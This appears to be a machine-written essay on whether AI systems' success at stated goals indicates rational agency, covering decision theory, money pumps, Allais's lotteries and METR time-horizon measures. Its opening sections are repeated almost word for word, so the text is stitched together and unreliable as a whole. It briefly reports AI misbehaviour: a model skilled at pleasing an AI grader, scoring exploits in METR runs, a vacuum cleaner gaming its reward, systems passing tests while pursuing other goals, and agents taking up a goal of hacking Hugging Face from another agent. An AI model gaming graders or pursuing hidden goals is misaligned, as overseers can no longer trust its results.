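# Whether competence at reaching stated goals indicates rational agency in artificial systems

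## What would it take for success to be evidence of rational agency?

Rational agency is the capacity to pursue goals in a way that meets some standard of reason. Philosophers, economists and sociologists mostly have people in mind when they discuss it, and they disagree about the standard. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the term for machines. Kibble reports in *Communication Breakdown* that a leading textbook defines a rational agent as something that perceives its environment and acts to maximise the expected value of some performance measure. Companies also sell "AI agents", which complete many of the tasks people set them. Whether their success is evidence of rational agency depends on what else could have produced it and on which standard of rationality applies.

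A stated goal is one that someone else has written into a system's instructions, test or training signal, whether or not the system pursues it. Competence is how reliably a system reaches stated goals across a given range of tasks and conditions. An agent is a system whose behaviour comes from something that works as goals and something that works as information about the world. A rational agent also meets a standard of rationality.

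That definition of "agent" is a working one, because the field has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found this lack of agreement in a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems. It cites OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, emphasises a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. Under OpenAI's definition, anything that completes a task unaided is an agent, so the inference from success to agency is true by definition and uninformative. If the definition instead refers to the source of the behaviour, we still have to find out whether a successful system is an agent.

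### A thermostat, a chess engine and a system that repairs software

A thermostat's stated goal is to keep a room at, say, 20 degrees. A sensor closes a circuit when the temperature drops below the set point and opens it when the room is warm again. In an ordinary house it hardly ever fails. In the textbook scheme that Kibble surveys, such a device would belong at the lowest level, among "reflex agents", which respond to what they sense by if-then rules that a lookup table could hold. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a thermostat is not an agent in any stronger sense, because it reacts, whereas agency begins when a system selects, orders and revises its behaviour in relation to an aim. Accounts of agency can differ even on this simple case, since a generous reader of the working definition might still count the set point as a goal and the sensor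 reading as information.

A chess engine has the stated goal of winning. It generates its legal moves, the possible replies, and the replies to those, scores the positions at the end of each line, and plays the move that leads to the best score against the best defence. It plays well even in positions no one has ever reached, because it works out each choice afresh. In the textbook scheme it comes close to the top level, the "utility-based agent", which compares courses of action on a scale of value. But the programmer set that scale, so if a tournament decided that stalemate counts as a win, the engine would keep avoiding stalemate in winning positions until someone rewrote its scoring.

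The system that repairs software is harder to classify. It is built around a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers wrap the model in a scaffold, a second program that passes it files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A user supplies a bug report and some tests. The model reads the code, proposes an edit, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. No line of the system's code records the goal the way the thermostat's dial records its set point. The model also learned from a great deal of public software, which may include this repair. The tests could therefore pass because the system worked towards a fix or because the model recalled one.

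### What "it reaches its goals" runs together

People say of all three systems that they reach their goals. The remark can answer any of these questions:

1. Does the system succeed?
2. Does it succeed because it pursues the goal?
3. Is the pursuit rational, and by which standard?

Once someone has defined success, a system's successes can be counted. The count has to be reported with the range of tasks tested, since a thermostat scores nearly perfectly but has only one task.

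Whether a system succeeds because it pursues the goal is a question about causes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), written for mathematicians who might join the field, records an old objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. Kibble finds a version of this objection in the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a drone attacks a target because of what its designers and operators want, not because of any desire of its own. *Math for AI safety* replies that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do.

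## What would it take for success to be evidence of rational agency?

Rational agency is the capacity to act for goals in a way that meets some standard of reason. Philosophers, economists and sociologists, who mostly have people in mind, disagree about the standard. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the term to machines. Kibble reports in *Communication Breakdown* that a leading textbook defines a rational agent as something that perceives its environment and acts so as to maximise the expected value of some performance measure. Companies sell "AI agents" that complete many of the tasks people set them. Whether their success is evidence of rational agency depends on what else could have produced it and on what counts as rational.

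A stated goal is one that someone other than the system has written into its instructions, test or training signal, and the system may or may not pursue it. Competence is how reliably a system reaches stated goals over a range of tasks and conditions. An agent is a system whose behaviour comes from something that functions as goals and something that functions as information about the world. A rational agent also meets a standard of rationality.

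That definition of "agent" is a working one, because the field has not agreed on any. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found this lack of agreement in a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems. It cites OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasises a language model directing its own processes and its use of tools. On OpenAI's wording, any system that accomplishes tasks unaided is an agent, so inferring agency from success tells us nothing new. If the definition refers to the source of the behaviour, whether a successful system is an agent remains an open question.

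### A thermostat, a chess engine and a system that repairs software

A thermostat's stated goal is to keep a room at, say, 20 degrees. A sensor closes a circuit when the temperature drops below the set point and opens it when the room is warm again, and in an ordinary house this hardly ever fails. The textbook scheme that Kibble summarises places such a device at the bottom, among "reflex agents", which respond to what they sense by if-then rules that a lookup table could hold. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, denies that a thermostat is an agent in any stronger sense, because it only reacts, whereas agency begins when a system selects, orders and revises its behaviour in relation to an aim. A generous reader of the working definition might still count the set point as a goal and the sensor reading as information, so accounts of agency can disagree even about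 a thermostat.

A chess engine's stated goal is to win. It generates its legal moves and the lines of play that could follow, scores the position at the end of each line, and plays the move that leads to the best score against the best defence. Because it works out each choice afresh, it plays well even in positions no one has reached before. In the textbook scheme it comes close to the top level, the "utility-based agent", which compares courses of action on a scale of value. But the programmer set that scale. If a tournament decided to count stalemate as a win, the engine would still avoid stalemate in winning positions until someone rewrote its scoring.

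The system that repairs software is harder to classify. It uses a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers connect the model to a scaffold, a second program that passes it files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A user supplies a bug report and some tests. The model reads the code, proposes an edit, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. No line of the system's code holds the goal the way a dial holds the thermostat's set point. The text the model learned from also includes a great deal of public software, perhaps including this repair. The tests could therefore pass because the model worked towards a fix or because it recalled one.

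### What "it reaches its goals" runs together

People say of all three systems that they reach their goals. The remark can answer any of these questions:

1. Does the system succeed?
2. Does it succeed because it pursues the goal?
3. Is the pursuit rational, and by which standard?

A system's successes can be counted once someone has decided what counts as success. A report of the success rate also has to include the range of tasks, since a thermostat scores nearly perfectly on its only task.

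Whether a system succeeds because it pursues the goal is a question about what causes its success. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, records an old objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator alone. Kibble finds a version of this in the philosopher Donald Davidson, for whom a drone attacks a target because of what its designers and operators want, not because of any desire of its own. *Math for AI safety* replies that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do. That is true, but people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is warm, so the way they talk about a system does not settle what is going on inside it.

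Goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour is aimed at a goal, can also vary independently of the ability to reach that goal. A poor chess player may try hard to win and still lose, while a beginner who has memorised a trap may win without understanding why. A highly capable system may also aim at something slightly different from what the user had in mind. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as such a system, one that solves extremely hard problems, has great trouble telling what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will mark highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but the combination is coherent.

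There are several standards for rational agency. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies four lines of theory to language-model agents, including Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which holds that a rational agent manages limited resources well. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) requires both compliance with the rules and deliberation about goals, and concludes from simulated scenarios that AI driving agents are not rational. It extends this conclusion to current AI systems generally, arguing that they lack common sense, but driving simulations cannot support so general a claim.

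The deepest division is over whether rationality requires more than choosing suitable means to one's ends. Decision theorists broadly hold that an agent is rational when its choices fit its own beliefs and preferences, whatever those preferences are for. In the usual formal version, the agent maximises expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Critics of instrumental reason, including the Frankfurt School of social theorists and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, reply that finding means to given ends is at most a part of reason, and that a rational being must also be able to examine its ends or defend its claims to others.

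### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

P(success | rational agent) ÷ P(success | not a rational agent)

Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 therefore leaves the odds unchanged.

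Suppose a system is either a rational agent or a memorised routine, and someone considers the two equally likely. The system then takes either a familiar test, similar to material it has seen before, or an altered one, with the details changed so that the old answers no longer fit. All figures here are invented.

| Test | Success if a rational agent | Success if a memorised routine | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
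|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 53% | about 33% |
| Altered | 80% | 10% | 8 | about 89% | about 18% |

On the familiar test, a success turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 53%. On the altered test, the odds become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A success on the altered test is much stronger evidence, even though the agent does worse on it, because the routine would rarely succeed there. It would take about eighteen independent successes on familiar tests to shift belief as far as one success on the altered test. Repeated runs of the same item are not independent and add almost nothing, because a routine that has memorised an answer will produce it every time.

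The final probability also depends on the initial one. Someone who began at 10% instead of 50% would end at about 47% after a success on the altered test.

The phrase "not a rational agent" is more troublesome for AI, because it covers much more than memorised routines. A system might pursue some other goal and pass tests because passing serves that goal. It might well succeed on the altered test 80% of the time, as would an agent that pursues the stated goal, so the ratio of their success rates would be 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point, arguing that as systems become more capable, successful behaviour becomes a weaker signal of alignment, meaning whether a system has the objectives its makers intended. Another system might be excellent at finding means but unable to question an end. On a task whose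 goal is fixed from the start, it should do as well as a being that could question the goal but sees no reason to. If rationality includes the ability to question ends, no number of such tasks will show which of the two is rational.

### Measuring competence in 2026

The simplest measure is a success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

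*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the best-known measure of success, the 50% time horizon. This is the time that humans typically take over tasks which a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI agent six times on each task, checks suspicious runs for tricks that exploit the scoring, and fits a curve for the probability of success. For a task that takes a person time *t* and a model with horizon *h*, the curve is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when *t* = *h*.

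Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, by this measure, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

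A time horizon also doesn't show how success is distributed across tasks. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The likelihood ratio would shift towards a memorised routine if the tasks it always solves are the ones that resemble its training material, and away from one if resemblance makes no difference. The overall success rate can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it doesn't include an estimate of how a different kind of system would have done on the same tasks.

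Progress is also best documented where training has been most direct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, fields that AI companies have targeted and in which a computer can check the answer. Heavy practice on one kind of task probably raises the chance that even a narrow routine will succeed, and so pushes the ratio towards 1. Success outside the practised range therefore deserves more weight, though heavy practice does not show that the systems are memorising.

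All these measures start from a goal that someone else has set. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile review by Witkin, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Lee observes that in workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals may change as the work goes on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in workplaces.

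METR has begun to test such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans. These tasks require judgment about what is worth doing or what makes an argument good, so they come closer to the dispute over the standard, although METR still chose the assignments.

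### Directed and self-directed behaviour

Initiative may be what is missing. Presgraves (2026) argues in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* that time horizons measure only directed autonomy, which is how much a system can do once someone has told it to act, and that whether it acts without instruction is a separate matter. He scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for periods of use and once for idle periods. To reach level 4 when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether activity that comes from the system's internal state continues.

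Three task agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged between 2.29 and 2.43 in use and between 0.57 and 1.86 when idle, and users or developers had scheduled everything they did when idle. Only Airi, a companion program, passed the test, with an idle average of 3.86. Presgraves, who developed Airi, was the only rater and scored the other five systems largely from public documentation, so the comparison with Airi is weak evidence. Airi's high score also depends on his decision not to count a timer that only wakes the program as a trigger. These problems do not undermine the distinction between directed and self-directed behaviour, which does not depend on the scores.

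It is less clear what self-direction has to do with rational agency. A locksmith who works only when customers call is no less an agent, and a program that sends messages all night because its internal state keeps shifting need not be pursuing anything. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts waiting, restraint and asking for clarification as potentially highly agentic, because they can keep behaviour in line with what the system is supposed to do. Self-direction matters more to those who think a rational agent must help choose its own ends, but even they would want to know how it chose them.

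Whether a system set its own goal can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *Math for AI safety*, the goal came from another AI agent rather than from a human. Each agent that received the goal was doing directed work, but if the group is treated as one system that includes the agent that issued the goal, then that system set the goal itself.

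## What does decision theory mean by a rational agent?

In decision theory, a rational agent is one whose choices fit its own beliefs and preferences, so someone who spends her life collecting bottle tops can be as rational as someone who spends hers fighting malaria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what is appropriate to want and reasonable to believe. AI researchers adopted this account, but had the designer set the goal instead of the agent.

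### From preferences to utilities

In the usual formal version, a rational agent maximises expected utility, which for an option L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

where u(O) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome O. It isn't obvious where these numbers come from, or why a rational agent should weight them by probability and add them up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with both problems in 1944 by starting from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. They put four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences. In the table, A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that it finds them equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

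| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one that lies between them. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. | For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |

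Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough risk of death for a gain of $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do cross the street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a tiny risk of death, so the implication is less absurd than it can look.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure temperature with different zeros and units. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, and the theorem leaves open whether the utilities correspond to anything inside the agent.

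Suppose an engineer has to deal with a bug. She likes a full repair (A) best, then a workaround (B), then leaving the bug in place (C). She is indifferent between a certain workaround and a gamble with a 70% chance of a full repair and a 30% chance of nothing. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She now has two plans to choose from:

- Rewriting the module gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.
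- Patching the module gives a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

She should choose the patch. The same answer follows from the axioms without assigning any utilities. A workaround is as good to her as a 70% chance of a full repair, so by independence a 90% chance of a workaround is as good as a 63% chance of a full repair, which is better than a 60% chance. If she had put C at 20 and A at 30, the plans would have scored 26 and 26.3, and the patch would still have ranked higher. Neither scale can be used to compare how strongly she and other people feel about the outcomes. A colleague with the same preferences might find all three outcomes tolerable, while she dreads C.

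### Savage's probabilities

The engineer knew her probabilities, but in most real decisions nobody supplies them. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from preferences as well. His agent chooses between acts, and an act yields an outcome for each possible state of the world. A walk without an umbrella, for instance, is pleasant if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. If the agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u, such that the agent ranks every act f by

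U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s. P represents how confident the agent is that each state is the actual one.

Preferences between bets can reveal how confident someone is. The engineer could be offered a choice between winning a prize if the bug is in the parser and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when 65 of the balls are red, her probability that the bug is in the parser is 0.65. This method assumes that she values the prize equally however things turn out, and that the size of the prize doesn't affect how likely she thinks it is that the bug is in the parser. Savage's theory has an axiom for each assumption.

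The theorem's strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Savage assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as a walk that is miserably wet whether or not it rains. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids these impossible acts, but it allows the same preferences to fit several probability functions that rank events differently by likelihood. Even a complete list of a rational agent's preferences might therefore not reveal what it believes.

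### Money pumps

The axioms need some defence, since a person could break them and see nothing wrong with doing so. The usual defence of transitivity is that breaking it costs money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar and, when two cups taste the same to her, prefers the one with less sugar. She therefore prefers one lump (A) to two (B), and two to three (C). But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes the sweeter cup better, so she prefers C to A.

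Suppose she has A and a dealer charges a fee of 1 per swap. She pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. She now has the cup she started with and is 3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. This works with any fee small enough that she would rather pay it and swap than keep the cup she has, and anyone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay something to swap.

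She can avoid this loss if she knows the offers in advance. At the third offer she would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave her with A after paying three fees. She would rather keep C, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second, paying one fee for a cup she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson replies with a different set of offers, in which foresight causes the loss. The dealer first offers to let her keep A for a fee of 1 and end the dealing there. If she declines, he will offer B in exchange for A at no charge, and if she declines that, C in exchange for A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So her first choice is really between B and paying 1 to keep A. She pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three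 offers.

Some decision theorists answer that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it, whatever it would prefer later. Here that would mean turning down B and then C, even though she prefers C to the A she is holding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences in this way seems to contradict what it means to have a preference.

Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic version of the argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C, also violates transitivity, yet the dealer's swaps don't exploit her. Mongin adds that both steps of the classic argument are disputed: that someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and that being exploitable makes her irrational. Gustafsson has extended the argument to other violations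 of transitivity. He also offers money pumps for completeness and independence, but for continuity he claims only something close to one.

A system could have cyclic preferences and still pass every test of competence, as long as no test included the right series of offers.

### How AI took over the idea

Kibble reports the textbook definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). They begin with the idea that a rational agent does the right thing, and as a first approximation they take the right action to be the one that will make the agent most successful. The designer chooses the criterion for success, which they call a performance measure.

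The textbook's notion of an agent is very broad. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's slides based on the book, lists humans, robots and thermostats as agents. Each has an agent function, f: P* → A, which assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. In the book's standard example, a vacuum cleaner moves between two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. The designer might award a point for each clean square at each moment. If she instead awarded points for each act of cleaning, the cleaner could raise its score by tipping its dirt out and sucking it up again.

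The performance measure replaces utility but comes from outside the agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from the agent's own preferences, so an agent can't be irrational just for preferring the wrong things. A vacuum cleaner that consistently worked to keep the floor dirty could satisfy all four of their axioms and still be irrational by Russell and Norvig's definition. That definition therefore makes a stated goal part of what it means to be rational, whereas decision theorists would first ask whether the system has that goal.

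The textbook definition also leaves open how the agent arrives at its actions. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) distinguish rational reasoning from rational behaviour and note that researchers usually assess behaviour because it is easier to observe. Correct inference is only one way to behave rationally. A memorised routine that stored the right action for every situation it meets would also qualify, so under this definition, showing that a system uses such a routine would not show that it isn't rational.

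Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went further in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more.

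This definition equates intelligence with competence over a very wide range of tasks. As with OpenAI's definition of an agent, broad competence is then no longer evidence of intelligence, but another name for it. Success on some tasks can still be evidence of success on others.

### Sound bets that lose

Russell and Norvig's first approximation is flawed because which action will succeed can depend on things that nobody could know. Their full definition therefore refers to the expected score, given the agent's evidence and built-in knowledge, according to *Intelligent Agents* (2023), a reader's notes on the textbook. Choosing whatever turns out best would be perfection, which the definition does not require. A person who turns down a bad bet has chosen well even if the bet would have won.

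The engineer's two plans show that the better choice can lead to the worse outcome more often than not. By her own preferences, the patch is the better plan, because it rarely leaves her with nothing and so has the higher expected utility. But the rewrite has a 60% chance of giving her a full repair, which the patch cannot do. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the rewrite turns out better 60% of the time, the patch 36%, and they tie the remaining 4%. An observer who judged the plans by counting full repairs would wrongly conclude that the rewrite was the rational choice.

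Repeated attempts help an observer judge the agent's choices, provided the observer scores outcomes the way the agent does. Over many attempts, the average utility of each plan approaches its expected utility. Here the plans' expected utilities differ by only 0.03, and results vary so much that it would take about 1,260 attempts with each plan for that difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. When options are this close, a short run of successes or failures is weak evidence of how well an agent chooses.

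### Preferences with gaps

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They argue that it is not sufficient because it does not settle which preferences are worth having. Their argument that it is not necessary starts with the completeness axiom.

They imagine a person who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may judge neither option better. That doesn't make them equally good, because if they were, adding $100 to one would make it the better option, and it probably wouldn't. If "preference" just means what a person chooses, she satisfies completeness as soon as she picks one. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and on that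 view her preferences are incomplete.

A defender of completeness can try to make her lose money through a series of swaps, called a money pump. Call the two options A and B, and let A⁻ be A with $100 less. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A⁻. So she may swap A for B and later B for A⁻, which leaves her $100 worse off than if she had kept A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the philosopher Elliott Thornley's answer that she only has to refuse any offer worse than something she has already turned down. She remembers giving up A, so she refuses A⁻ and keeps B. They also report that Petersen has turned this answer into a formal rule for series of choices, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

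The dispute is over whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice. Gustafsson assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so A has no bearing on the choice between B and A⁻. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good argument that cases like this count against the principle. The coffee drinker could escape the pump only by turning down a cup she preferred, but the person with a gap has no preference between B and A⁻, so she can take into account that she gave up A and save $100 without acting against a preference.

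If they are right, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms are also in doubt, because by their account those arguments rely on completeness. The usual fallback, which goes back to Jeffrey, is to require only that an agent could fill in the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. On this view, an agent can be rational even though no single utility function represents its preferences. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires, since he is concerned with whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms.

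### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais presented choices in which many people violate independence without seeming irrational. In the following version, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

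Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than risk getting nothing. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, because they might get nothing either way and L₃ has the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. If we set u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

The philosopher John Broome defends the standard theory by describing the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 is worse than simply getting nothing, so the $0 in L₁ is a different outcome from the $0 in L₃, and the contradiction disappears. But a theorist could explain away any violation this way, and then no choice would count as irrational. Gustafsson, who faces the same problem with money pumps, proposes treating two outcomes as different only when it can be rational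 to care about the difference. This stops theorists from explaining away every violation, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

The philosopher Lara Buchak changes the theory instead. In her version, how much an outcome adds to an option's value depends partly on what else could happen. A risk function represents how willing the agent is to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good. Under this theory, people who choose as Allais described can be rational.

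Defenders of independence reply that such people can't keep to their own plans. Suppose the organiser first announces whether the ticket is one of the last 66, and the person chooses only if it isn't. In both pairs of lotteries she then faces the same choice, between a certain $2,400 and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. To follow her original preferences, she must take the certain $2,400 in one case and the gamble in the other. If she looks only at what she can still get, she will choose the same way both times and break one of her plans. Peter Hammond generalised this argument to show that only an agent who maximises expected utility can always carry out the plan that looked best at the start. His critics reject the assumption that she should look only at what she can still get, which was also disputed in the argument over completeness.

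### Limited computing power

An agent that accepted every axiom might still be unable to follow them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a practical amount of time. Their example is someone who prefers road networks on which a salesperson could visit every town for less than a certain cost. The preference is easy to state, but checking whether a large network satisfies it can take a huge amount of computation.

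Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi set out four standards of rationality that Russell has distinguished, which a chess engine can illustrate. A perfectly rational engine would always play the best move. An engine with calculative rationality would eventually find the best move, perhaps by searching every line to the end of the game, but long after its time had run out. Under Simon's bounded rationality, the engine would play the first move it found that was good enough. A boundedly optimal engine would run a program that does at least as well, on average, as any other program could on the same machine in the same time.

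Psychologists have developed a similar idea for people called resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time and mental effort. Apparent mistakes can look sensible by this standard. For example, acting from habit saves the time and effort of planning when time is short.

A defender of expected utility can accept all this by including the time spent thinking in the calculation. If another hour of analysis would raise the value of the engineer's best plan from 0.63 to 0.65, but using the hour would lose her 0.05, she should stop and act. Expected utility then becomes a standard for methods of choosing, and single choices may fall short of it. But she would also have to estimate what the hour was worth before using it, which takes time too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi accept that bounded optimality is hard to achieve in practice. Limited computing power is therefore a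 strong objection to requiring that every choice maximise expected utility, but a much weaker objection to using expected utility to compare methods.

Under this revised standard, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what resources the system used to achieve it. A chess engine that beats its rival by examining a thousand times as many positions is the more competent player, but it may use its computing power much less efficiently.

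## Does success show that a system maximises expected utility?

Evaluators count successes one task at a time, so a system with inconsistent preferences can still pass every test. Even if its preferences are consistent, it may have no internal states that function as utilities or beliefs.

### Three successes and a cycle

Suppose a customer asks a system that writes software to build the same program three times, and each time will accept either of two designs. The fast design runs quickly, the small design uses little memory, and the clear design is easy for people to read. The system picks fast over small, small over clear, and clear over fast. All three programs pass their tests, so its success rate is 100%. But no utility function fits its choices, because it would need u(fast) > u(small) > u(clear) > u(fast).

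The tests miss the cycle because each job has its own pass mark. Scoring all the jobs on one scale would expose it. For instance, if the three designs sold for different prices, the system would pick the cheaper of two designs at least once, whatever the order of the prices.

The choices might still be reasonable. Perhaps the third customer planned to maintain the program for years, while the first just wanted it to run quickly. The fast design would then be a different outcome for each of them, and the choices would not form a cycle. To find a real inconsistency, a researcher has to keep the circumstances the same for each choice. This is easier with language models than with people, because the researcher can ask a model each question in a new session, where it has no record of its earlier answers.

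A system that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. A system that almost never cycles over hundreds of triples is therefore very unlikely to be choosing at random, though it may still be incompetent. A program that always picks the option with the longer description, and breaks ties alphabetically, never cycles, but it would be useless for most work.

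### From consistent choices to utilities and beliefs

Philosophers interpret representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, in two ways. On an "as if" reading, the utilities and probabilities only summarise the agent's preferences. On this reading, having a utility function just means choosing as someone maximising that function would, so the program that picks longer descriptions has one. Realists think utilities and degrees of belief are states of the agent that help produce its choices. On their view, utilities and probabilities that fit every choice can still misdescribe the agent.

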